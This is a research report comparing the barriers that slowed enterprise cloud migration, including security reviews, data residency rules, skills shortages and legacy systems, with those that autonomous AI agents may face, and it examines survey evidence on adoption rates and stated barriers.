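# Frictions that slowed enterprise cloud migration and whether they will slow autonomous agents

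## What are cloud migration, autonomous agents and adoption frictions?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. A provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the machines and uses them to serve many customers. A public cloud is a cloud service that any company can buy. Cloud migration means moving a company's existing applications and data from its own machines to a cloud provider's. Migration was slow, with companies moving roughly a third of their computing in about two decades. In surveys, managers attributed the delay to security reviews, rules on where data may be stored, fear of depending on one supplier, a shortage of skills, old software and slow purchasing.

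An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools without a person approving each step. Companies are now deciding whether to use agents in their operations, and many of the departments that vetted the cloud will presumably vet agents too. The question is whether the cloud delays will recur, and the answer may well differ by barrier.

### From owning computers to renting them

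Before the cloud, a company that wanted to run a new application bought servers, put them in its own data centre (a room or building with power, cooling and network lines) and paid staff to maintain them. It also had to guess how many servers it would need. *Amazon EC2 Beta*, the 2006 blog post that announced AWS's rented servers, explains that machines sit idle if a company buys too many, and visitors get a "site too busy" message if it buys too few. Amazon instead rented out virtual machines, each a slice of a physical server that behaves like a whole one, for 10 cents an hour. At first it offered only one type of machine in one US region, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026).

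Renting servers saved money because demand was uneven. *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust et al., 2010) cites estimates that servers in data centres ran at 5% to 20% of capacity on average. Owners had to buy enough servers for the busiest hour, when many services need 2 to 10 times their average. In the paper's example, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. Over a day it uses 300 × 24 = 7,200 server-hours, but an owner with 500 machines pays for 500 × 24 = 12,000. Renting is therefore cheaper as long as a rented server-hour costs less than about 1.7 times an owned one. Renting a server also took minutes, while buying and installing one could take weeks. This let the start-up Animoto go from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days when it caught on with Facebook users.

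The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts cloud services into three types. Simmon (2018), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, tells them apart by what the customer rents and who mainly uses it:

- Infrastructure services supply raw computing and storage, and a company's IT staff install what they like on it. Amazon's EC2 is one.
- Platform services run applications that the customer's developers write, and the provider looks after everything underneath. Google's App Engine is one.
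- Software services are finished applications for ordinary users, such as web-based email.

Armbrust and colleagues did not separate infrastructure from platforms because they found no clear line between the two. The distinction still matters here because it determines how much of the security work the customer must do. A company that rents bare servers has to secure far more of the software itself than one that rents a platform.

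*Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud* (Fahmideh, Daneshgar and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "migration" only for a switch away from a system already in use, so a start-up that writes its first program on rented servers is not migrating. Much of the difficulty of migration lies in the existing system. Some older applications can handle a heavier load only on a more powerful machine, whereas the cloud mostly supplies extra capacity as more machines. Such an application may run in the cloud, but it cannot grow and shrink with demand until programmers change its design.

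Companies can avoid redesigning an old application. AWS's *About the migration strategies* lists seven options. A company can switch the application off, leave it where it is, copy it across unchanged ("lift and shift"), buy a replacement, or rewrite it, and the remaining two are variations on copying. AWS advises against rewriting during a large migration because it is the most complex option. Fahmideh and colleagues also describe partial migrations, in which a company moves only the database or only the program logic and keeps the rest in-house.

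In *Growth of AI Through a Cloud Lens*, Hashimoto (2023) credits lift and shift with a good part of the cloud's early success and says that early platform services, which often could not work with old applications, had less impact. The argument seems plausible, but it is based on experience in the cloud software business rather than measurements. It also suggests some caution about statistics, because a company's cloud share rises whenever it builds something new there, even if it has moved no old applications.

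### What an autonomous agent does

When a customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund, an autonomous agent can handle the request. It reads the email, finds the order in the sales system and compares the case with the shop's refund policy. If the policy requires a photograph and there is none, it writes back to ask for one. It then sends the payment, enters the refund in the ledger and closes the complaint. A large language model, the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT, chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence set in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents this way, as models using tools in a loop, and names customer support, including refunds, and coding as two especially promising uses among Anthropic's customers.

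A chatbot given the same email would explain the refund policy, and a clerk would do the rest. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents because the model in them does not control the work. Fixed automation does act, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. A script might refund every order under $50 that comes back within 30 days and send everything else, including the kettle with no photograph, to a clerk.

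Real products are harder to place than these examples. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term still has no widely accepted definition, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic stress different things, OpenAI the independent completion of tasks and Anthropic the model's control over its own steps. The definition used here is close to the one in *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, which turns on action "without per-step human approval". (The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* keeps the phrase "agentic AI" for several agents working together. "Agent" covers both below.)

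*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent agents that met a fairly exacting test. Each had to make at least three tool calls without help, have permission to change things on a computer, and handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Even so, 13 of the 30 are business platforms, which typically place some agent steps inside a workflow designed by a person. A company with such a platform can truthfully say in a survey that it uses agents, even if most of what it runs is fixed automation.

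How much freedom an agent has also depends partly on how it is set up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same refund agent can wait for a clerk's consent to every payment or only to large ones. OpenAI recommends requiring consent for large payments until the company trusts the agent more. A doubtful buyer can therefore start early under tight control, though the agent may then save the clerk less work.

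The main difference between the two technologies is that the cloud changed where software runs, while an agent changes who does the work. The clerk still decided refunds after the shop moved its sales system to Amazon, but stops deciding most of them once the shop installs the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its answer, whereas an agent can do harm directly, and Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound from step to step. A buyer of agents has to settle who gave the system its authority and who answers for its mistakes, which are questions that cloud migration hardly raised. Agents also raise many of the same questions about data and suppliers as the cloud, because nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which companies mostly rent over the internet.

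### Three kinds of friction

A friction is anything that delays or limits use of a technology after it works well enough to be worth buying. This excludes shortcomings of the product itself, such as an agent getting one refund in five wrong. In practice the line is blurry, since "well enough" depends on the buyer. Hashimoto recalls that Amazon's rented servers had no persistent storage until 2008 and no private networks until 2009. A small start-up could manage without these features but a bank probably could not, so the missing features could explain why a bank stayed away in 2007, even without frictions such as slow committees.

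Frictions also differ in how they affect timing. A one-off delay, such as the first security approval of a new supplier, postpones the start of use and then ends. A pace limit slows every further step. For example, if only a handful of a company's engineers know how to move an application, the shortage slows each move. A ceiling prevents some uses altogether. Data residency rules, which require a company to keep data in a given country or region, can do this, and AWS lists them among the reasons to leave an application where it is.

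How much a barrier affects migration depends on its kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 600 applications and without barriers would move 100 a year, finishing in six years. A one-off delay of a year would extend that to seven years, and a pace limit that halves the rate would extend it to twelve. A ceiling that bars 150 applications from moving would end the migration after four and a half years, with a quarter of the applications never moved. Let *d* be the delay in years, *r* the share of applications that the company moves each year and *C* the largest share that can ever move. Once the delay is over, the share moved after *t* years is the smaller of *r* × (*t* − *d*) and *C*. Actual adoption does not follow a straight line, but a forecaster still needs to know which of the three quantities a barrier changes.

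This sorting is new to this report, and placing a barrier in it is a matter of judgement. Earlier studies mostly sort barriers by subject. *A survey study on major technical barriers* (Phaphoom, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 11 industry surveys and grouped the barriers as technical, security, financial, or legal and organisational. Most of those surveys counted how many respondents named each barrier, which doesn't show whether a barrier lasted three months or ten years. Armbrust and colleagues came closer to the sorting used here, dividing ten obstacles to the cloud into three that affect adoption, five that affect growth, and two that concern policy and business.

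The way a barrier affects adoption can also change. Security review causes a one-off delay if the company approves a supplier once, but it limits the pace of adoption if every new application needs its own review. A data residency rule may stop being a ceiling on adoption when the provider opens a data centre in the required country.

Three questions help to judge how much of each cloud barrier carries over to agents:

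1. Does its cause exist for agents? Part of the work of cloud migration was getting old applications out of company data centres, and a company can install a refund agent without moving any.
2. Did cloud adoption already remove it? A company that has kept its customer records with Amazon for years has already decided that an outside firm may hold them, though perhaps not that an AI system may act on them.
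3. Can agents or their makers reduce it? Amazon filled the gaps in storage and networking within about three years. OpenAI's guide describes agents that operate old software through its screens, as a person would, and suggests vendor security reviews as a task for agents. OpenAI sells the technology, so these are possibilities to check against the record of actual deployments.

### Two measures of adoption

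Adoption can mean the share of firms that use a technology at all, or the share of work the technology does. A shop whose agent handles one refund in fifty counts as a full adopter by the first measure, but its adoption rate for refund work is 2% by the second.

Surveys of AI in general, not just agents, show how wide the gap can be between how widely AI is adopted and how much it is used. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI, but that the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. According to the trade publication TechInformed, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of US workers said they used AI on the job in early 2026, but that AI use took up 5.2% of all work hours. *What Work Does Generative AI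 Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Both figures are far below the other survey's 69%, probably largely because the two surveys asked different questions of different sets of firms.

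Hours of use can understate how deeply agents have been adopted, because an agent that works alone takes up hardly any of a person's time. The share of tasks that agents complete would be a better measure, though harder to collect. Cloud surveys have long used a rough equivalent, the share of workloads (individual applications or computing jobs) that run in the cloud. The figure of roughly a third after two decades is one such share.

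## How slowly did companies move to the cloud?

The share of firms that pay for some cloud service has risen slowly but steadily for over a decade. The share of large companies' workloads in the public cloud rose quickly for a few years, then slowly, and has not grown since 2023.

Online business software is older than rented servers. Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, started in 1999, seven years before Amazon launched its server rental service, EC2. Companies at first used the public cloud mainly to build new applications. According to *Top 10 Facts Tech Leaders Should Know About Cloud Migration* (Nelson, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019), a report from the research firm Forrester, the popularity of moving existing applications began with Amazon's 2015 customer conference, where Jim Fowler, the chief information officer of General Electric, recommended Amazon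 Web Services as an outsourcing option and not just a place for new applications. So although the public cloud is two decades old, migration in the strict sense of moving existing applications has been common for only about one decade.

### Firms that pay for any cloud service

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they pay for any cloud services. The share that did rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026) gives 45.3% for 2023. The share therefore grew by about 3 percentage points a year up to 2023 and 3.7 a year since, with no sign of a plateau. Still, nearly half of these firms paid for no cloud services in 2025, 19 years after Amazon's EC2 opened.

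Cloud adoption varies widely between countries. According to Eurostat, 65% of companies in Finland and 8% in Bulgaria used cloud services in 2018. By 2025 the share had risen to 79% in Finland and 17.8% in Bulgaria, which was the EU average in 2014.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use cloud services. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 85% of large businesses bought cloud services in 2025, against 52% of small and medium-sized ones. Destatis' *Enterprises using cloud computing services* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Germany a year later, with shares of 46% for firms with 10 to 49 employees, 64% for those with 50 to 249, and 83% for larger ones. Since most firms are small, the EU average mainly reflects small firms.

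The overall adoption rate also mainly reflects email use. Of the EU firms that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85% used them for email and about 72% for office software, but only 30% for enterprise resource planning (ERP), the core software behind purchasing, production and logistics. About 28% rented computing power to run their own software, the category closest to what EC2 sells. Among all EU firms, about 45% used cloud email, 16% used cloud ERP and 15% rented computing power.

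Part of the gap between email and ERP exists because many firms have no ERP system to move to the cloud, not because they are reluctant to move one. Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026) shows that 41% of small firms use ERP software of any kind, compared with 89% of large ones.

### The share of workloads in the public cloud

The longest series on large companies comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which polls about 100 CIOs, usually twice a year. It asks what percentage of their applications they have moved to public cloud platforms, such as AWS and Microsoft's Azure, and what percentage they expect to have moved in three years. The bank does not sell cloud services, but it seeks business from companies that do. Its *IT Spending Survey* (Borges, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results back to 2014. The table compares some of the forecasts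 with what the CIOs reported roughly three years later.

| Survey | Share in the public cloud | Share expected in three years | Share reported about three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| June 2016 | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| December 2016 | 18% | 38% | 23% |
| June 2018 | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| June 2021 | 21% | 40% | 29% |
| March 2023 | 31% | 51% | 27% |

The press picked up the June 2018 survey, in which CIOs put the share of workloads in the cloud at 18% and expected it to reach 34%, but reports differed on the date. Becker's Hospital Review's *CIOs expect one-third of workloads to run in cloud by 2019* gives the end of 2019, whereas CIO Dive says within three years. Three years must be right, because that is the period Goldman asks about, and June 2018 is the only survey in the series with both figures. The forecast was therefore for mid-2021, when the share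 was 21%, a rise of 3 points instead of the expected 16.

Technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *Mainframes, ML and digital transformation* (2021) that big companies had less than a quarter of their work in the cloud and were moving more slowly than they had expected. He took the figure from a Goldman chart, so it is not a second measurement. His *AI eats the world* (2025), also citing Goldman, still put the share at only 30%. The usual shorthand, "roughly a third", is slightly too high, because the series peaked at 31% in March 2023 and stood at 27% in May 2026.

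A single survey of 100 people is not very reliable. The reported share jumped to 26% in December 2018 and was back at 19% six months later, and the recent drop from 29% to 27% could easily be noise too. Between June and December 2016, the expected share doubled from 19% to 38%, while the current share rose from 11% to 18%. That looks more like a change in who answered, or in how they understood the question, than actual migration over six months.

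But the misses are too consistent to be noise. CIOs' forecasts were too low until 2016, and every forecast from December 2016 on that has come due was too high by at least ten percentage points. CIOs also kept pushing their target back. In every survey from December 2019 to May 2026, they expected to have between 40% and 51% of their applications in the public cloud three years later.

Morgan Stanley's surveys show the same thing. In the second quarter of 2018, the CIOs it polled expected about 28% of application workloads to be in the public cloud by the end of that year and 48% by the end of 2021, according to Business Insider's *9 trends that are keeping IT spending at record highs*. In late 2022, Morgan Stanley polled 100 technology buyers, 73 in the US and 27 in Europe. Fierce Network's *CIOs say nearly half of enterprise application workloads could reside in the public cloud* reports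 that the share was then 27% and that respondents expected it to reach almost half by the end of 2025. The share was still about what CIOs had expected for the end of 2018, and the expected date for reaching about half had slipped by four years. Goldman's figure of 29% in November 2025 suggests that the second forecast was also too high.

The cloud can keep growing while its share stays flat. If a company's applications grow by half and its cloud share stays at 28%, the number it runs in the cloud also grows by half. But the shift away from companies' own machines has stalled. Borges and colleagues suspect that generative AI is partly responsible, since companies now weigh migration together with their AI plans. This may be true of the last three years, but it can't explain the misses of 2019 to 2022.

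### Why other surveys report more

Many published figures are far higher than these, mostly because they measure something different. RightScale (2018), a seller of cloud management tools, found that 96% of its respondents used the cloud and 92% used the public cloud. Those figures include any use, even a single test server in AWS.

Surveys that do count workloads often include private clouds, in which a company runs its own servers as a shared pool and departments pay for what they use. In mid-2016 the analyst firm 451 Research polled more than 1,200 IT professionals and found that 41% of workloads ran in some kind of cloud. *Enterprise IT executives expect 60% of workloads will run in the cloud* (Alsop, 2016) reports that 14% of workloads were in private clouds on the companies' own premises, 14% were finished software services, and just 6% ran on rented infrastructure. Goldman's figure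 for the same month was 11%. Estimates of the cloud's share in June 2016 could therefore range from 6% to 41%, depending on what counted as cloud, without any of them being wrong. eWeek's *Survey Shows Enterprises to Keep Moving From Private to Public Cloud* reports that only 37% of workloads were still on-premises in a poll by LogicMonitor, which sells monitoring software, but the other 63% were not necessarily in the public cloud.

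The best evidence against a slow migration comes from the consultancy Bain. *The Cloud Is Growing Faster than Expected* (Brinda and Woolley, 2019) reports that companies surveyed in 2014 expected a third of their workloads to be in the cloud by 2018 and reached that share a year early, in 2017. Goldman's CIOs reported about 20% that year. Bain asked about "cloud services", which may include more than Goldman's list of public platforms, and that could account for much of the difference. Both surveys show that forecasts from 2014 were too low. Bain's respondents then expected to pass 50% by the end of 2022, but similar forecasts failed in both banks' surveys.

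CIOs may also undercount their companies' cloud use. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Cloud Adoption Numbers* (Darrow, 2016) describes a 2016 Morgan Stanley survey in which 53% of 100 CIOs said their companies used no public cloud infrastructure. IT staff found this hard to believe, and some suggested that the CIOs did not know what was happening in their own organisations. Evans similarly says that up to half of the software in big companies does not come through the IT department. Actual cloud use is therefore probably somewhat higher than CIOs report. But undercounting seems less likely to explain a decade of missed forecasts, unless it got steadily worse.

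### Workloads that stayed put or came back

Some companies that seem to have delayed had sound economic reasons. A company that needs the same number of servers day and night has no idle machines to save on, so renting costs more if the provider's hourly price is any higher than the company's own hourly cost. Darrow adds the charges for moving data around and out of the cloud, and describes a school of thought that says even satisfied customers should leave once they are big enough. Dropbox, the file storage company, had by then moved 90% of its operations off Amazon and onto its own systems.

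Surveys suggest that companies move many workloads back from the cloud. Foundry's *Cloud Computing Study*, a 2026 survey by a publisher of technology magazines, covered 527 people involved in buying cloud services, all at organisations that already used them. On average, they reported that 22% of workloads had moved back to their companies' own premises and that another 24% were due to follow. Yet 74% said their organisation had sped up its migration to the cloud over the past year. Both can be true if companies move some applications to the cloud while moving others back, which would help explain why Goldman's share is flat.

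Other surveys of returning workloads come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. Broadcom, which owns the private-cloud software maker VMware, polled 1,800 senior IT decision makers, and half had moved workloads from public to private clouds, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey sees rise of AI workloads driving more private cloud adoption*. In a survey by the data software company Cloudera, 66% of respondents had moved AI workloads back from the public cloud, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloudera survey 66 percent repatriated AI workloads from public cloud* (2026). These figures can overstate the return from the cloud, just as RightScale's 96% can overstate the move to it, because a company that has brought back one application counts as much as Dropbox.

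Workloads moved back from the cloud explain at most a third of the 24-point miss in the March 2023 forecast, and probably less, since some of them moved back before 2023. This rough estimate assumes that Foundry's 22% is the share of workloads once moved to the cloud that have come back, and that Goldman's companies resemble Foundry's. The 27% of workloads now in the cloud is then 78% of what went there, so about 35% went (0.27 ÷ 0.78) and 8 points returned. If the 22% were instead a share of everything a company runs, nearly half of all workloads would at some time have been in the public cloud, which is hard to reconcile with a Goldman series that never exceeded 31%.

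Companies moved some workloads back from the cloud for reasons other than poor value. Security was the most common reason in Foundry's survey, at 60%, followed by cost and performance at 42% each and data sovereignty at 40%. Returns due to cost don't count as friction in the sense used here, because the cloud was not worth buying for those workloads. Survey respondents also cite security and sovereignty among the barriers that kept other migrations from starting.

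Also, not every application outside the public cloud is late. In VMware's *Private Cloud Outlook 2025* (2025), only 15% of respondents wanted an all-public model. VMware has an interest in that result, but Goldman's CIOs also expect to have only 47% of their applications in the public cloud by 2029. As a rough estimate, their forecast implies that about 20% of applications are overdue, meaning that they are worth moving but have not moved, and frictions are probably the reason. The applications that CIOs don't expect to move are harder to interpret. CIOs may be leaving an application out of their plans because it is cheaper where it is, or because they have already given up on moving it.

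## Which barriers to cloud adoption did studies find, and how strong is the evidence?

Managers named security more often than any other barrier to cloud adoption, and it also has the strongest evidence. The evidence for the other barriers is weaker than the number of studies suggests, mostly because researchers asked managers what worried them and rarely checked what had stopped them. A stated barrier is a worry reported in a survey, while a demonstrated barrier actually kept companies out of the cloud or slowed them down. Demonstrating a barrier requires a comparison, for instance between companies that moved and companies that didn't. The distinction between stated and demonstrated barriers matters for agents because a worry that never delayed a cloud project is a poor reason to expect delays in adopting agents.

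### What managers named

Phaphoom and colleagues found 11 industry surveys from 2011 to 2013 that covered barriers to cloud adoption. The table lists the top answers from each. "Integration" means connecting cloud services to the software a company runs itself, and "portability" means being able to move to another provider.

| Sponsor and year | Respondents | Leading barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Colt, 2011 | 500 IT decision-makers, EU | Security 63%, integration 57%, performance and reliability 55% |
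| PwC, 2011 | 489 business executives, worldwide | Security 62%, integration 42%, portability 41% |
| IDC for the European Commission, 2011 | 1,056 IT decision-makers, EU | Legal matters, security, trust, unclear costs and benefits |
| KPMG, 2012 | 650 senior executives at organisations using the cloud | Cost of implementation 33%, integration 31%, data loss and privacy 30% |
| KPMG, 2012 | 179 cloud providers, on their customers' concerns | Loss of control 48%, integration 41%, data loss and privacy 39% |
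| TechSoup, 2012 | 10,500 people working for non-profits | Lack of knowledge 60%, cost 49%, data security 45%, lack of trust 45% |
| NTT, 2013 | 300 CIOs and senior IT decision-makers, UK | Complexity of existing systems 56% |
| IDG, 2013 | 1,358 readers of its technology sites | Security 66%, integration 47%, meeting company and industry standards 35% |
| North Bridge and GigaOM, 2013 | 855 cloud vendors, business users and IT decision-makers | Reliability, bandwidth and complexity 65%; regulation, compliance and privacy 63% |
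| Everest Group and Cloud Connect, 2013 | 302 cloud customers, providers and advisers, EU | Security, integration |
| IDC and TELUS, 2013 | 250 senior leaders at large organisations, Canada | Compliance and security (in the previous year's survey) |

Security and integration came first and second in four of the surveys (Colt, PwC, IDG and Everest). But the order depends a lot on who answered. KPMG's 650 executives all worked at organisations that already used the cloud, and only 30% named data loss and privacy. TechSoup's respondents worked for non-profits, many of which presumably had no IT department, and their top barrier was lack of knowledge, regardless of country or size.

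The answers a survey offers also affect its results. North Bridge, a venture capital firm, grouped reliability, bandwidth and complexity together, so we can't tell how much of its 65% figure is due to complexity.

NTT's result is more informative than most because its respondents were talking about large-scale adoption. Some 77% of their organisations had already adopted at least one cloud service. Complicated old systems had evidently not kept these organisations out of the cloud, so if the 56% who blamed complexity were right, it was slowing migration. However, 89% of NTT's public-sector respondents raised security.

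### Which worries went with staying out

Phaphoom and colleagues also ran their own survey in April and May 2011, posting a questionnaire on LinkedIn, Twitter, Facebook and cloud computing forums. Of the 352 people who answered all the main questions, 202 worked for organisations that had decided to move to the cloud (adopters) and 150 for organisations that had not (non-adopters). Respondents rated six concerns on a five-point scale, and the researchers tested whether non-adopters were more concerned than adopters.

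The third column below, calculated from the paper's average ranks, gives the chance that a randomly chosen non-adopter is more concerned than a randomly chosen adopter. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in the same direction, if the two groups were equally concerned.

| Concern | Respondents who rated it important | Chance that the non-adopter is more concerned | p-value |
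|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 90% | 50% | 0.453 |
| Data privacy | 88% | 55% | 0.044 |
| Integration | 79% | 47% | 0.180 |
| Portability | 68% | 55% | 0.047 |
| Security | 60% | 63% | below 0.001 |
| Migration complexity | 36% | 54% | 0.098 |

Nine in ten respondents cared about availability (whether the service stays up), but adopters and non-adopters cared about it equally, so it can't explain who adopted the cloud. Although security ranked only fifth by the number of respondents who cared about it, it best distinguished adopters from non-adopters.

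The gaps for privacy and portability are small and could easily be due to chance. Six independent tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one false positive. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and only the security result meets the resulting 0.8% threshold. The tests also looked for a difference in only one direction. With the more usual two-sided test, the p-values for privacy and portability would both be around 0.09, so neither would be significant even without the correction.

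Phaphoom and colleagues then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to test how well the concerns predicted adoption. They entered each respondent's industry and continent first, then let the procedure add concerns one at a time as long as the fit improved. It added only security and integration. Guessing "adopter" for everyone would be right 57.4% of the time (202 out of 352). The final model was right 69.9% of the time, or for 44 more people, but it still misclassified 64 of the 150 non-adopters. Some of the gain is probably due to industry, since technology firms were clearly more likely to adopt. The researchers also tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to, which tends to overstate accuracy.

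The paper reports an "up to 26-fold increase in the non-adoption likelihood" due to security concerns. This figure is a ratio of odds, comparing people who strongly agreed that security was a barrier with people who strongly disagreed. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of the unworried organisations stay out of the cloud. Their odds of staying out are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 26 gives the worried organisations odds of 6.5, which is a probability of 6.5 ÷ 7.5, or about 87%, a little more than four times the probability for the unworried ones.

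This would still be a large effect, but the estimate is extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.7 to 410. With the same 20% starting point, the worried organisations' probability of staying out of the cloud could be anywhere from 30% to 99%. The estimate is probably so imprecise because the baseline group, respondents who strongly disagreed, was small. Compared with respondents who disagreed, but not strongly, the most worried had about 6 times the odds of staying out.

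The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Respondents judged whether the other five concerns were important or affected their decision, but for security they judged whether sharing security information with a vendor "is a barrier to my organization adopting cloud computing". People whose organisation has not adopted the cloud are more likely to agree with that, whatever the real reason it hasn't. The question on migration complexity was about the need to move all services at once. Companies usually migrate in stages, so the low score is little evidence of how hard it is to move an old system.

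In the model, greater concern about integration was associated with more cloud adoption (p = 0.047), the opposite of what would be expected from a barrier. Phaphoom and colleagues conclude that integration is unlikely to stop a company from moving to the cloud, and suggest that adopters know about the problem and have looked for solutions. That seems plausible, but companies may also discover how hard integration is only once they start connecting systems, in which case it would slow the later steps of a migration without preventing the first. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether any of the concerns came before the decision to adopt.

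Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any barrier that delays every company equally. If every company needed an extra year to sign a contract, the comparison would not show procurement as a barrier. Phaphoom and colleagues did not ask about procurement or skills in any case.

### What the wider research adds

Many academic studies of cloud adoption start from the technology-organisation-environment framework, which Tornatzky and colleagues proposed in 1990. *Drivers affecting cloud ERP deployment decisions* (2019) describes its three parts. Technology covers what a company already uses and what it could buy. Organisation covers the company's resources, and environment covers the structure of its industry, the available suppliers and regulation. For a hospital considering a cloud system for patient records, technology would include its current records software, organisation would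 include its budget and IT staff, and environment would include the law on health data.

Researchers typically turn each part of the framework into a few questionnaire items, ask managers whether they have adopted the cloud or intend to, and check which answers are correlated. The framework is a useful checklist because it keeps researchers from considering only technology. It doesn't predict which factor will matter most or how long a delay will last.

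Results vary widely between studies. Phaphoom and colleagues list a 2014 study of Taiwanese hospitals with 60 responses, in which data security was the most critical concern. In a 2013 study of small and medium-sized firms, with 101 responses and 12 factors including security, only the decision-maker's knowledge of the cloud was significantly related to adoption.

*Cloud Computing Adoption*, by Wulf, Westner and Strahringer, combined 62 studies from 2009 to 2019 by counting how many found that each factor raised adoption, lowered it or made no significant difference. This method, called vote counting, is cruder than a full meta-analysis, which would pool effect sizes and give more weight to larger samples. In a vote count, a survey of 60 people gets the same weight as one of 600, and a small study that misses a real effect counts as evidence against that effect.

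Security risk lowered adoption in 24 of the 30 studies that examined it (80%) and had no significant effect in the other six. This is much stronger evidence on security than one online survey can give. But perceived benefits raised adoption in 20 of 25 studies, also 80%, and cost savings did so in 21 of 27. Companies that stayed out may therefore have expected too little from the cloud, which is not a friction. Support from top management raised adoption in 14 of 17 studies. The risk of outages, which nearly everyone in Phaphoom and colleagues' survey cared about, lowered adoption in only three of six studies.

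The vote count has the same weaknesses as the studies in it. Many measured the intention to adopt rather than adoption itself. Of the 39 newer studies, 20 did not specify whether they meant public or private clouds, although a private cloud avoids some of the security and legal concerns. Wulf and colleagues also point out that most studies ask individual managers about an organisation-wide decision that they may not have made or even know much about.

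### What official statistics show

Statistical offices don't sell cloud services, and they survey far more firms than most academics can. In early 2014, Eurostat asked firms what limited their use of the cloud. Among firms already using it, 39% cited the risk of a security breach, more than any other factor, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014). The legal news service Out-Law reported that users also cited uncertainty about where their data was and which country's law applied. Among firms that didn't use the cloud, 42% cited insufficient knowledge and 37% cited the risk of a breach, according to Whelan (2015).

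Security was named as a barrier by 39% of users and 37% of non-users. If fear of a breach had kept firms out, one would expect a wider gap. The comparison is rough, because users answered about expanding their use and non-users about starting, but the small gap is hard to reconcile with the large effect in Phaphoom and colleagues' survey.

Large firms named security as a barrier much more often than small and medium-sized ones, by 57% to 38%, according to Saran (2014), in *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe*. Yet they were twice as likely to use the public cloud, at 24% against 12%. Large firms have more to protect, but they also have more to gain from the cloud and more staff to deal with the risks. Unless size alone explains the difference, these numbers suggest that security concerns did more to limit what large firms put in the cloud than to keep them out of it.

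The answer "insufficient knowledge" is harder to interpret than "security". Statistics Finland (2014) worded it as lack of information or expertise, and 42% of Finnish non-users chose it. Security and data location followed at 28% each, then cost at 26% and legal uncertainty at 23%. A firm could choose this answer because it had a shortage of skills, with no engineers who could run cloud systems, or because nobody there had looked into the cloud.

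The official surveys also left out several likely barriers. Statistics Norway's *Factors preventing purchase of cloud computing services, by employed and industry* (2015) covers five reasons for not buying: security, data location, legal uncertainty, cost and insufficient knowledge. It omits old systems, lock-in and slow procurement, so a firm held up by 20-year-old software could not give that as its reason.

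### Why stated barriers mislead

Sponsorship is a reason for caution. Colt, NTT and TELUS are telecoms companies that sell cloud services, and KPMG and PwC sell advice on using them. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A cloud seller gains little from publicising its customers' fears unless it also sells help with them. For example, 42% of IT leaders in Colt's survey felt unable to fully assess the risks of the cloud, which could lead their companies to hire outside advisers.

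Sellers can also misjudge their customers. In KPMG's survey of providers, 48% thought their clients worried most about losing control, while customers in KPMG's other survey put implementation cost first. The providers' biggest difficulty, cited by 38%, was showing clear evidence of savings.

Another problem is that people who have never used a technology may fear things that users don't. The IDC and TELUS survey found a wide gap between Canadian users and non-users of the public cloud, and 76% of those with experience considered it easy to use and integrate. Compliance and security had been the main barriers a year earlier, but now 59% of respondents thought the cloud could improve compliance and 56% thought it could improve security. This fits Wulf and colleagues' count, in which previous cloud experience raised adoption in all seven studies that examined it.

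This doesn't prove that fears fade with use. Companies with fewer worries may have started earlier, and TELUS had an interest in the result. Security was still the most common reason for moving workloads back out of the cloud in Foundry's 2026 survey, even though the respondents had plenty of experience with it.

Managers may also give a more acceptable reason than their real one. For example, they may say the cloud is not secure enough when they fear that their team, which runs the servers, would lose its work. Direct evidence for this is scarce. The closest is Wu's thesis, *Adopting Cloud Systems*, on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. In 303 responses from Taiwanese manufacturing and service firms, the costs and benefits of switching influenced how risky the cloud seemed, and perceived risk increased the organisation's resistance. Some of what managers report as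 risk may therefore be reluctance to go through the switch. But switching can also create real risks, such as data loss, and the survey can't separate these from reluctance.
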